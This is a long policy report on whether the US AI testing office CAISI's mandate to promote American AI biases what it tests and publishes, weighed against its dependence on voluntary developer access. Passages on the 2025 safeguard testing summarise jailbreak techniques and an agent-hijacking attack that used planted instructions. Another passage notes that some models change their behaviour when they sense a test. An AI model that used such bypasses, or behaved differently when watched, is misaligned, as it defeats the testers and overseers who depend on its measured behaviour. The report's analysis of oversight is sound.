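# Whether a promotion mandate matters for AI testers without enforcement power

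## What government AI testers do, and what they cannot do

A government AI testing body is a public office that measures what advanced AI models can do and how they might cause harm. Britain and the United States each set one up in late 2023. These offices test some of the models built by private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, often before the public can use them (pre-deployment testing). Neither office has enforcement power, the legal authority to compel access to a model, delay or block its release, or punish its developer. Each gets access to an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

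The British office, UK AISI, was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when it became the AI Security Institute. The American one is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency inside the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and since autumn 2026 has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This report uses CAISI, the better-known abbreviation, for the whole period since June 2025. Besides testing models, CAISI has orders to serve the AI industry and to advance American AI abroad. People who follow its work disagree about whether those orders damage the testing, and the answer depends largely on what the testing involves.

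### From agreement to report

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the U.S. AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, these gave the institute access to major new models before and after their release. Such memoranda are not legally binding, as Jackson noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024). The access is voluntary, so the developer decides whether to grant it and may end it.

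The developer then hands over the model, and the version it provides affects what the tester can learn. Commercial models are trained to refuse dangerous requests and have filters that catch some of what the training misses. Testing the ordinary product mainly shows how well these safeguards work. To find out what the model could do for someone who got past them, the tester needs a version without them. Developers "frequently" supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the May 2026 announcement of three newer agreements.

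CAISI's tests concentrate on cyberattack, biology and chemistry, where a capable model might help someone do large-scale harm. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a recruiting page from December 2025, describes some of the work. For cyberattack, staff measure whether a model can find software vulnerabilities, write code to exploit them, and automate the surrounding steps. Some of these tests run automatically and others involve people. In biology and chemistry, staff use computational tests to measure how well a model can predict the behaviour of biological molecules or design new ones. Staff also attack the models themselves, using jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safeguards) and prompt injections (hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads). They also study whether anyone can detect a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave.

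Much of the work goes into the tests themselves. CAISI's staff check whether a benchmark is statistically valid, whether one AI model can reliably grade another's answers, and how uncertain a score is. They have also written about models that cheat on the tests. Experts from other agencies may join an evaluation, and the 2026 agreements allow testing in classified settings. The final score therefore depends on many human decisions about which tasks to set, how hard to push the model and what to compare it with.

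The testers then tell the developer what they found. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that when Anthropic worked with the office, testers could get around the model's safety mechanisms by claiming that a human had already reviewed the request, or by substituting characters in the text. Anthropic patched both vulnerabilities. NIST calls such results "voluntary product improvements", because a developer may also read the findings and release the model unchanged.

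The testers' findings sometimes reach the public too. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. In July 2026 CAISI and UK AISI reported that the safeguards of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had not stopped it from attempting to develop cyber exploits. Congressman Ro Khanna (2026) quoted that passage in a letter to the Commerce Secretary. Findings can also appear in a system card, the document that reports a model's tests and risks at release, but the developer writes it.

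When the testing body writes the report itself, it chooses which findings to release and how to present them. It engages in selective publication if it releases some findings and withholds others depending on what they say, and in framing if it chooses comparisons, emphasis and wording that change the impression a true finding gives. The testers may not control what gets published, however. In June 2026, Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to the White House about reports that CAISI had received an order to stop publishing.

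### How the office changed

The Biden administration announced the original institute in November 2023 to lead the government's efforts on "AI safety and trust", particularly by evaluating the most advanced models (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2023). The following May, NIST (2024) listed the institute's goals as advancing the science of AI safety, spreading its practices and supporting the institutions around it. Industry's interests already played a part. NIST's notice of the August 2024 agreements describes the institute's tests and guidelines as a way to "accelerate safe AI innovation", and the institute was already part of a department charged with promoting economic growth.

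On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's Commerce Secretary, renamed the institute CAISI and rewrote its duties. The press release called the new centre "pro-innovation" and "pro-science", and in it Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation under the guise of national security. He promised that innovators would no longer face those limits and that CAISI would keep their systems secure to national security standards. Carvao (2025), writing the next day, read this as a shift of emphasis from safety to secure innovation and found the language "somewhat contradictory", because Lutnick was promising both adherence to standards and freedom from them.

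Testing continued under the new name. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST said the office had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, but did not say what had changed. So the 2025 rewrite affected the agreements themselves, at least in some form. Later that month, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website describing the three new agreements and gave no reason, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer.

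The office's leadership was less steady than its testing. In April 2026 the White House removed a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and NIST's director took over as acting head. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a news report that Lutnick had by then already invited two White House officials to co-manage the office, and that in October the administration was planning to move three of the office's senior staff to the White House. The office's latest renaming came about because President Trump ordered the executive branch on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence* explains.

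### The mandate

The governing text is still the one Lutnick issued in June 2025. U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) makes CAISI "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. Government" for testing and for research on "harnessing and securing" commercial AI. To that end CAISI is to:

- develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry write voluntary standards;
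- make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattack and biological or chemical weapons;
- assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition;
- look for security vulnerabilities, backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems;
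- coordinate with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies on methods and evaluations;
- represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies", and ensure American "dominance" of international AI standards.

Evaluating dangerous capabilities, searching for backdoors and coordinating with other agencies are testing work. Opposing foreign regulation and securing dominance over standards are promotion, because measuring a model achieves neither. The "point of contact" role is a milder form of promotion. Developers need someone in government to talk to, and a tester that depends on their consent needs a working relationship with them. But the phrase suggests that the companies CAISI examines are something like its clients.

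The comparison of American with adversary systems is harder to classify. It is a useful measurement, but it shows who is ahead in a competition that the same office has orders to help the United States win. A promotion mandate is an official instruction to advance an industry's growth, exports or standing, given to a body that also assesses the industry's risks. CAISI has one on any reading of this text, though most of its listed duties would make sense without it.

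The mandate's wording also treats American and foreign systems differently. In his introduction, Lutnick speaks of finding threats in systems "developed in the U.S. and abroad", and the capability evaluations cover both, but the duty to look for backdoors and covert malicious behaviour mentions only adversaries' systems. None of the six duties obliges CAISI to publish a finding. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave it seventeen further tasks. One of these, which Khanna quotes, is to publish, "as appropriate", evaluations of whether Chinese models echo Communist Party talking points and censorship. The mandate leaves publication of findings about American models to discretion.

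The autumn 2026 name change altered none of this. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists the same six duties, with "SI" in place of "AI".

### What CAISI cannot do

These duties come from Commerce Secretary Lutnick. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a background paper for a congressional hearing, describes him as having restructured the institute and assigned its tasks himself. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from a think tank that former Trump officials founded, objects that CAISI lacks statutory authorization and adequate funding. The Biden-era institute's legal basis was no firmer, since it rested on an executive order. A Secretary can therefore remove the promotional duties as easily as Lutnick added them, and can also remove the testing.

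A bill in Congress, the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would establish the centre in law. The committee approved it unanimously in June 2026. The bill's stated purpose is to ensure "continued United States leadership" in AI research, development and evaluation, so it might well write the promotional part of the mandate into law rather than remove it.

CAISI currently has no power to block a release or to make a developer hand over a model or act on a finding. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that Congress had enacted no law creating broad regulatory authority over AI, and CAISI's agreements are voluntary. Transformer wrote in July 2026 that nobody at the AI companies or in the federal government is legally obliged to listen to it. By contrast, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests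 cars, publishes the data and sets binding safety standards.

The US government does have ways to stop a model. In 2026 the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, which took them offline for a time, and it delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, formally made the decision on the Anthropic models, but according to Transformer, CAISI was only peripherally involved. Its staff seem to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its technical capabilities, but a struggle among White House staff, cabinet members and business leaders decided the outcome. The power to stop a model lay in another part of the Commerce Department, and no rule tied its use to CAISI's test results.

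### Money and staff

CAISI's budget is small, though sources disagree on the amount. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts it at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's. Transformer puts it at about $15 million for 2026 and UK AISI's at almost six times as much.

The Associated Press and Transformer give different figures for the American budget because only Transformer counts a loan. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, which is the figure the Associated Press uses. Transformer adds half of another $10 million, which CAISI borrowed from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading agencies' technology, and is spreading over two years. The outlets nearly agree on the British budget, since one's ratio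 implies about $80 million and the other's a little under $90 million. The $15 million figure is better for estimating what CAISI could spend in 2026, while $10 million better reflects what it can rely on from year to year.

UK AISI also has more than three times CAISI's staff, by Transformer's count. Any American agency in this field struggles to hire because federal pay tops out at around $250,000, according to the America First Policy Institute, and AI companies offer far more. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress in 2026 that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026). The pending bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the proposal until someone could estimate the cost of the work.

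### Promotion and policing in one office

An office that must both promote an industry and check its hazards faces a promotion-policing conflict when an accurate finding would hurt the industry. Some findings can serve both tasks. If a tester finds a way around a model's safeguards and the developer fixes it, the public is safer and the product is better. But suppose CAISI found that a leading American model gave real help with designing a pathogen, in the same month that a foreign government was deciding whether to restrict such models. CAISI's mandate includes both measuring that capability and arguing against burdensome foreign rules, and its own finding would be the best evidence for the restriction.

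This conflict can matter even if nobody acts in bad faith. It comes from the office's instructions, so it exists whether or not any official has ever softened a sentence. Its existence alone doesn't show how large the effect is, because professional habit or outside scrutiny might lead an office to resist the pressure.

It is fairly easy to see how a promotion mandate could do damage at an agency that issues licences. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and licensed American nuclear power until 1975, and the worry about such a body is that it will approve a plant it should refuse, or attach weaker conditions than the evidence calls for. CAISI does not approve models or attach conditions to their release. Developers can release a model whatever CAISI finds, and a favourable finding gives them no new legal permission. It is therefore harder to see what a promotion mandate could corrupt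 at CAISI.

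## The case that a promotion mandate distorts what gets published

Critics who think the mandate does damage locate the harm in the information that CAISI gives other people. At its strongest, their argument runs as follows:

1. A testing body without enforcement power affects the world only through what others learn from it.
2. What they learn depends partly on choices that the test results leave open, such as which model to examine and which finding to put first.
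3. A promotion mandate gives the people making those choices a reason to prefer some options to others.
4. The mandate therefore acts on the only lever the testing body has.

If this is right, CAISI's lack of power makes the conflict more serious. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, a comparison of six ways of governing AI, Rost (2026) points out that the US Food and Drug Administration can recall a medical device, change its label or withdraw its authorization. If an official there words a report too gently, the agency can still act on the facts. CAISI has no such powers, so a finding it withholds or softens loses most of the effect it could have had.

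Besides publishing findings, CAISI reports privately to developers, briefs officials and writes guidelines that companies may adopt. The argument covers these activities too, because they all work by informing or persuading someone. But the mandate probably does little harm to private feedback, since a developer that fixes a hole in its safeguards also gets a better product. The argument is strongest for publication, because a published finding also reaches people who might use it against the industry, such as foreign regulators, legislators and customers.

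### Six choices that test results leave open

Someone has to decide what to measure before a test and what to do with the numbers afterwards, and usually several choices are defensible. A mandate can bias the outcome by influencing which of these choices people make, even if nobody lies or notices the influence.

A promotion mandate can distort the choice of which models and risks to test. CAISI is small and cannot run most possible tests. Suppose an analyst follows the mandate's one-sided instruction on backdoors, spends a year on Chinese models and reports every result accurately. Readers will then know something about backdoors in Chinese models and nothing about those in American ones, and some will take the lack of findings as a sign that American models are safe. Politicians can narrow a tester's subject for other reasons too. Rost notes that UK AISI's remit went from broad AI safety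 to national security within 15 months and left out bias, discrimination and wider social harms. He describes the change as a political decision rather than a technical one.

**Choice of comparison.** GLM-5.2 is a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026 with open weights, meaning anyone can download and run it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put its overall capabilities level with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025. GLM-5.2 was therefore at least six months behind the leading American models, but it was probably the best open-weight model in the world. CAISI reported both comparisons, but an office could report only one without saying anything false.

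The right comparison also depends on who is asking. According to GovCon Exec, CAISI's earlier evaluation compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. Someone who wants to know which country leads will look at GPT-5. For a company that wants to run a model on its own computers, the relevant comparison is gpt-oss, because OpenAI lets customers download it but not GPT-5.

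Testers choose how hard to try to draw out a dangerous ability, a process they call elicitation. A model's score depends on the tools, instructions, time and number of attempts it gets. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* gives an example from the security company Semgrep, which tested how well AI systems find a flaw that lets one user open another user's records. Two configurations of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, scored 37% and 28%, and GLM-5.2 scored 39%. Semgrep's own system, with a workflow built for the task, scored between 53% and 61%. eWeek warns that these aren't clean comparisons between models, but they show that the set-up around a model can matter as much as the choice of model.

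A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to find it. Rost points out that tests can show that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Some models can also tell when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Testers have to stop looking at some point, and a dangerous ability in a Chinese model would make a welcome headline. If they search a little longer for one there than in an American model, the comparison will be misleading even though each score is accurate.

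Testers who accept the same data can still disagree about how much proof a warning requires. UK AISI has found that leading models succeed at more than 60% of benchmark tasks related to copying themselves, though it considers real-world self-replication unlikely under current conditions. One tester might call that an early warning, while another might wait until a model copies itself outside the laboratory.

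In CAISI's mandate, the Department of Commerce told it to focus on "demonstrable risks" when evaluating dangerous capabilities in general, but to assess "potential" vulnerabilities and the "possibility" of backdoors in adversaries' systems. An official who followed this wording closely would need less evidence to raise a concern about a Chinese model than about an American one. The difference may just be loose drafting, and there is a decent reason to look for backdoors on slight evidence, since whoever plants one will try to hide it.

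Under CAISI's mandate, whether and when to publish is discretionary. In June 2026 it reportedly received an order to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). An agency can withhold a report without saying anything false, and national security or commercial confidentiality will often be a respectable reason to do so.

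Officials can also choose when to publish. CAISI dated its GLM-5.2 assessment 8 July 2026, and NIST released it on 17 July. A nine-day delay is unremarkable, but no rule in the mandate would have prevented a delay of nine months. When no result is published, the public can't tell whether the testers found nothing, withheld what they found, or never got the model. In Britain, according to Rost, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public when a developer refuses to hand over a model before release.

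A promotion mandate can distort how results are announced. When CAISI published its DeepSeek evaluation, the NIST announcement quoted Commerce Secretary Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and that the result showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested three models from one company, but Lutnick drew a lesson about all foreign AI, including that of allies whose models CAISI had not examined. The scientists could have got every number right and had no say in his statement. The Department of Commerce used similar language when it approved exports of advanced chips to companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, saying that the approvals would "promote continued American AI dominance".

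### Who makes the argument

Few people defend all four steps, and the critics cited in news reports mostly have a narrower complaint. In a November 2026 Associated Press story carried by ABC News, some critics feared that CAISI's findings "could be altered or muted in deference to the tech industry". They were reacting to a new arrangement in which CAISI's officials informally report to a White House office. They worried about political interference that would benefit companies, but did not trace it to the 2025 mandate or point to a finding that anyone had altered. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, the only person the story quotes by name on this point, made a milder case for leaving such work to nonpartisan experts. Others told the Associated Press that closeness to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money.

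According to Transformer, which spoke to two people familiar with talks in the House Science Committee, lawmakers have considered moving CAISI from the Department of Commerce to the Department of Energy, War or State, partly because Commerce's mission of creating the conditions for economic growth could sometimes conflict with CAISI's concern for safety. The other departments also offer advantages, such as Energy's national security resources and its supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so the conflict is not the only reason for a move. If Commerce's mission is the problem, it dates from 2023, when the Biden administration put the original institute there, and deleting the promotional duties that Lutnick added would not fix it. The AI Security and Innovation Act calls for a study of moving CAISI out of NIST, but only to another part of Commerce, which would not fix the problem either.

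Scholars raised the question of independence before the mandate existed. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) examined the early British, American and Japanese institutes and advised them to be wary of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains undue influence over the officials who oversee it. They relayed concerns that close relations with companies could weaken oversight, especially where it rests on commitments the companies devised themselves, and that voluntary cooperation might reduce the appetite for effective regulation. But they considered close relations essential for testing unreleased models and called the relationship productive.

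Much changed after their paper, which in October 2024 described a clear safety mandate as one of the defining features of these institutes and discussed the criticism that they neglected innovation and competitiveness. Nine months later, Carvao described the American renaming as a turn towards speed and global competitiveness. His claim is about priorities, so it could be true even if no report had been doctored. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a release from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, instead presented the change as the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name".

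### Capture by companies and orders from government

Capture by companies and a promotional mission set by government are different problems. Capture works through relationships. Testers depend on companies for models and information, may hope to work for them later, and come to see things their way. This usually goes against an agency's official purpose. CAISI's promotion mandate, however, is an official purpose. A Commerce Secretary issued it in a press release, and a civil servant who follows it is doing the job. It would remain in force even if testers had no contact with companies.

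Capture by companies and a national promotion mandate would also produce different patterns. A captured tester would probably be lenient with the companies it works with, wherever they are based, and perhaps less so with an American company that refuses access. A tester following a promotion mandate would probably be lenient with American companies in general and hard on Chinese ones. These patterns are difficult to separate at CAISI because all five developers known to have agreements with it are American. Still, the government has at least sometimes influenced the companies, as when NIST renegotiated its earlier agreements to suit the Secretary's directives. An administration that wants American AI to win can also be hostile to a leading American AI company. According to Transformer, antipathy towards Anthropic was part of the reason the White House removed Collin Burns.

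The remedies differ too. Araujo and colleagues suggested that institutes guard against capture by being transparent and by keeping to technical work, leaving regulation to other agencies. Transparency can expose a private favour to a company, but it does much less about a mandate that has been on a government website since 2025. Keeping to technical work would help more, but the institute would have to give up its duty to oppose foreign regulation, which is diplomacy, and only the Secretary or Congress can remove that duty.

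Company influence and a promotion mandate are not fully separate. Companies may lobby for such a mandate, and officials ordered to help an industry will spend a lot of time with it. But finding no sign of company influence at CAISI would not by itself answer the argument about the mandate.

### Evidence from sponsored medical research

Medical researchers have studied at length whether an interest in the outcome shifts the conclusions of competent investigators. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review from Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, collected 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored drug or medical device studies with studies that had other funding. The reviewers pooled the results as risk ratios, which show how many times as often something happened in the sponsored studies as in the others.

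Sponsored studies reported favourable results for a product's effectiveness 1.27 times as often as independent studies (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37, from 25 papers). They reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51, from 29 papers). If 50 of every 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 67 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The estimate for harms came from only four papers, and its interval (0.64 to 2.93) is too wide to show whether sponsored studies differed from independent ones.

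The results on study quality are more telling for CAISI. Sponsored studies looked no worse than others on most standard checks, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments and followed them up. They looked better on blinding, which keeps people from knowing who received which treatment. Yet their conclusions agreed with their results less often than in other studies (risk ratio 0.83, 0.70 to 0.98, from six papers). The reviewers inferred an industry bias that the usual tools for judging a study do not detect. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists the ways the reviewers thought sponsors could influence a study: framing the question, designing and conducting the study, analysing the data, reporting selectively and putting "spin" on the conclusions. Nearly every choice an AI tester can make has a counterpart on that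 list.

It is unclear how far this finding carries over to CAISI. The review's senior author, Lisa Bero, called the evidence "definitive", but the review rated the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. Companies may also pay for trials of drugs that already look promising, which would produce some of the gap without any bias. A drug company owns the product and stands to make money from it, whereas CAISI's scientists draw government salaries and gain nothing directly when an American model looks good. They are more like researchers at a health ministry that also has orders to promote the country's drug exports, a group the review did not study.

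The review compared published studies, so it leaves out those that never appeared, and withholding a report is the most powerful choice on CAISI's list. These limits make the review a poor guide to the size of any effect at CAISI. It does support the claim that conclusions can lean towards a sponsor in work that passes the normal tests of quality, the part of the argument people tend to find hardest to believe.

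### What scientists and published methods can prevent

The best reply is that CAISI's staff are career scientists at a measurement agency who publish their methods. Transformer describes the office as widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI. People like this would damage their reputations if other researchers caught them skewing a result, and many could earn more elsewhere, so they could leave if someone ordered them to do it.

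The GLM-5.2 assessment is good evidence for the reply. CAISI called a Chinese model probably the most capable of its kind, which a crude propagandist for American AI would not have done, and described the model's safeguards and security as "mixed" rather than bad. According to the NIST summary, GLM-5.2 might resist hijacking and jailbreaks better than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested, though people who run the model themselves can get round its safeguards. The report includes appendices on its methods and error bars on its capability estimates.

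These safeguards work best on the choice of rival. If a report names the models and benchmarks, a reader can see that a comparison is unfair and make a better one. The safeguards work less well on the choice of effort, because a published method shows which tools the testers used and how many attempts they allowed, but not what another month of trying would have found. If the report states its threshold for concern, readers can at least argue with it. The safeguards also partly constrain the headline, since anyone can check a press release against the report, but few people will, and the scientists don't control what the Secretary says.

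Good scientific method does little to protect the choice of what to test. A scientist can run an assigned test fairly but cannot make up for a test that the office never assigned. Method protects the decision to publish even less, because disclosing how a test was run doesn't help if the report is never released. If officials above CAISI released only the findings that suited them, every published report could meet the highest scientific standards and the public would still get a skewed picture.

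Anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.2 and repeat CAISI's tests, so an unfairly harsh report on it would risk quick exposure. But hardly anyone can repeat a test on an unreleased American model, because that takes the developer's permission. A promotion mandate would push CAISI to be too hard on models like GLM-5.2 and too soft on unreleased American ones, and outsiders are less able to catch the second error.

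## The case that testing depends on partnership with industry

CAISI cannot test an unreleased model without the developer's permission. Defenders of its closeness to industry argue that a tester without legal powers depends on companies being willing to give it access, and that if they distrusted it, it would see only what any customer sees. They also argue that friendliness does less harm at CAISI than it would at a regulator, because CAISI does not issue licences that it could grant too easily.

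### What a willing developer can supply

Developers compete with one another, so they keep much of what they know about their best models secret. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants a much larger CAISI, argues that officials therefore know much less than the industry. It assumes that CAISI can assess proprietary models only under agreements with their developers. Being part of the government doesn't guarantee access. Weeks after Anthropic released Mythos, a model markedly better at carrying out cyberattacks on its own, the federal agency that defends critical infrastructure still had no access to it.

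In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their work with CAISI and UK AISI. Most of the detail about access in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) concerns the British office, while Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers the two offices together. Going by these accounts, a willing developer can supply:

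- unreleased systems, such as early versions of Anthropic's classifiers, the filters that spot and block attempts to misuse a model;
- versions without safeguards, so that testers can build an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against stronger and stronger defences;
- technical details, including the design of the safeguards, their known weaknesses, and live classifier scores that show a tester whether an attack is getting closer to working;
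- engineers' time, which meant daily contact with Anthropic during critical phases and roughly weekly meetings between OpenAI and UK AISI;
- repairs before release, because OpenAI could strengthen a prototype after each round of British attacks and then send it back for another.

A tester with an ordinary account would have to guess at most of this and might soon lose the account. OpenAI switched off its system for banning users while the UK AI Security Institute worked. By the end, finding an attack that got past all the defences set off so many alarms that OpenAI would probably have banned real attackers before they found one. *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, published by the institute, says that the institute's evaluations benefited from this depth of access.

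A developer can also stop giving testers access to its models. Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 out of British pre-release testing in September 2026, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

### The flaws that CAISI found

In the best-documented case, CAISI's staff looked for security holes in July 2025 in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. According to OpenAI, they found two. An attacker who exploited them could take control of the computer systems the agent could reach in a session, and pose as the user on websites where the user had logged in.

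CAISI's team first thought the security holes were useless to an attacker because of other protections. Then the team combined them with an agent hijacking attack, which uses planted instructions to turn the agent against its user, and the combination worked about half the time. The team used ChatGPT Agent to help find the holes. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

That benefits the people who use the product, but it supports the argument for access less than it seems to. CAISI used its early access to learn how the system was built, but the version it attacked was already public. A skilled outsider with a subscription might have found the same vulnerabilities, probably more slowly. The case is better evidence for the value of good communication with the company's engineers than for the value of seeing models before release.

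Anthropic's account is stronger on that point, because the testers worked on safeguards for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before those models came out. Besides using false claims of human review and substituted characters, they found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for many harmful requests. It encoded harmful exchanges so that Anthropic's filters missed them. Anthropic says it restructured its safeguards in response, because a patch would have stopped only that one attack. The testers also hid harmful text by breaking it into harmless-looking fragments, and built an automated system that repeatedly improved a weak jailbreak until it became universal.

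Anthropic doesn't say which office found which flaws, so CAISI's contribution is unknown. Both companies also chose which flaws to describe, and had an obvious reason to pick ones they had fixed. The total of more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 shows that developers kept giving CAISI access, but NIST did not say how many of the evaluations found a problem or led to a fix.

More recent evidence is less favourable to CAISI. Transformer found that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI but none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported flaws that the developers left out, but outsiders cannot count those in its favour.

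### Nothing to waive

A licensing agency can be lenient with a company by waiving a test, a deadline or a licence condition. CAISI can word a report gently, but it has no such requirements to waive.

Most of the work described in the 2025 accounts also gives the tester little reason to be gentle. A company that asks for help finding security holes gains nothing from a flattering report, since attackers will find whatever the testers leave out. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) presents the repair of these flaws as help for American developers against "malicious cyber actors". On this view, CAISI promotes the industry by finding flaws in its products, so promoting the industry does not conflict with policing it.

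The lack of power may even improve the testing. Araujo and colleagues argued that institutes are better placed to work with developers if they leave regulation to other agencies, and that lacking hard powers had spared them bureaucracy and political fights. Anthropic, for example, gave government testers a list of known vulnerabilities in its safeguards. A company's lawyers would probably be much more reluctant to give such a list to an office that could fine the company or block its next model.

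Someone else then has to regulate. Congressman Jay Obernolte described such an arrangement when he said, as MeriTalk reported, that CAISI's evaluations were essential to creating a "regulatory toolbox for our sectoral regulators", meaning the agencies that oversee particular industries, such as medicine or aviation.

This division of labour makes it easier to defend CAISI's lack of powers but harder to defend the claim that it has nothing to waive. Suppose a health regulator relies on a CAISI report to decide which safeguards a hospital needs before it uses a model. If CAISI has understated a weakness, the regulator will in good faith set conditions that are too light. CAISI will not have waived anything, but that doesn't help the hospital's patients. So the argument works for private bug reports but not for findings that other people use to make decisions about the industry.

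Araujo and colleagues also gave the case for the opposite arrangement, which is that one agency with both the expertise and the powers might write technically sounder rules that fit the industry better.

### Who defends the partnership

Officials present the partnership as compatible with independence. In NIST's notice announcing CAISI's new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, said "independent, rigorous measurement science" was essential and the agreements would help the office expand its work "in the public interest".

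In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), members of the House asking for more money for CAISI called NIST a "trusted and impartial leader" that had for over a century helped develop technical standards and promoted innovation across American industries. If they are right, NIST has long promoted innovation without losing its reputation. But a report on a dangerous model could embarrass the industry, which measurement standards rarely do.

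Senator Budd wrote in his letter about the halt to publication that NIST's experts had become a "trusted resource" for American AI companies by partnering with the leading ones. He also wanted CAISI's research published where possible, so he evidently thought partnership and openness were compatible.

Trade associations most like that the testing is voluntary. After CAISI was renamed in 2025, the Information Technology Industry Council said that continued voluntary testing would promote American innovation and protect national security, CIO Dive reported. Responding to the new agreements, the Business Software Alliance called CAISI the "right institutional home" for bringing companies together on a voluntary basis (BSA, 2026).

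Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked for a stronger CAISI and for the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. Lehane argued that American states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts, who have access to classified systems and the "capacity to work closely with our teams".

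OpenAI would clearly find one familiar federal tester easier to deal with than many state ones, but Lehane could still be right about where the expertise is. He also endorsed binding requirements on developers, including independent audits and incident reporting. Some support comes from outside industry. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, endorsing a bill that would authorize CAISI in law, wrote that American leadership "means nothing if the models we develop can't be trusted" (Office of Senator Young, *Future of AI Innovation*, 2026).

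### A developer's calculation

Publicity can affect a developer's decision to take part in testing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer gains 5 units from having its model tested, because it learns about flaws and can tell customers that the government has examined the product. It thinks there is a 30% chance that the testers will find something bad. If they would publish such a finding at once, and the developer would lose 20 units as a result, its expected loss is 0.3 × 20 = 6. That exceeds the gain of 5, so the developer refuses.

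Now suppose the testers give the developer notice and time to make repairs before they publish. The finding still comes out, but alongside news that the company has fixed the problem, so the developer loses only 10. The expected loss falls to 3, and the developer agrees. The public gets a repaired model and a later report, when it would otherwise have got neither.

The same calculation gives different answers for developers with different chances of a bad result. The table shows each developer's expected net gain from taking part.

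| Chance of an adverse finding | Immediate publication (cost 20) | Notice and time to repair (cost 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +1 | +3 |
| 30% | −1 | +2 |
| 60% | −7 | −1 |

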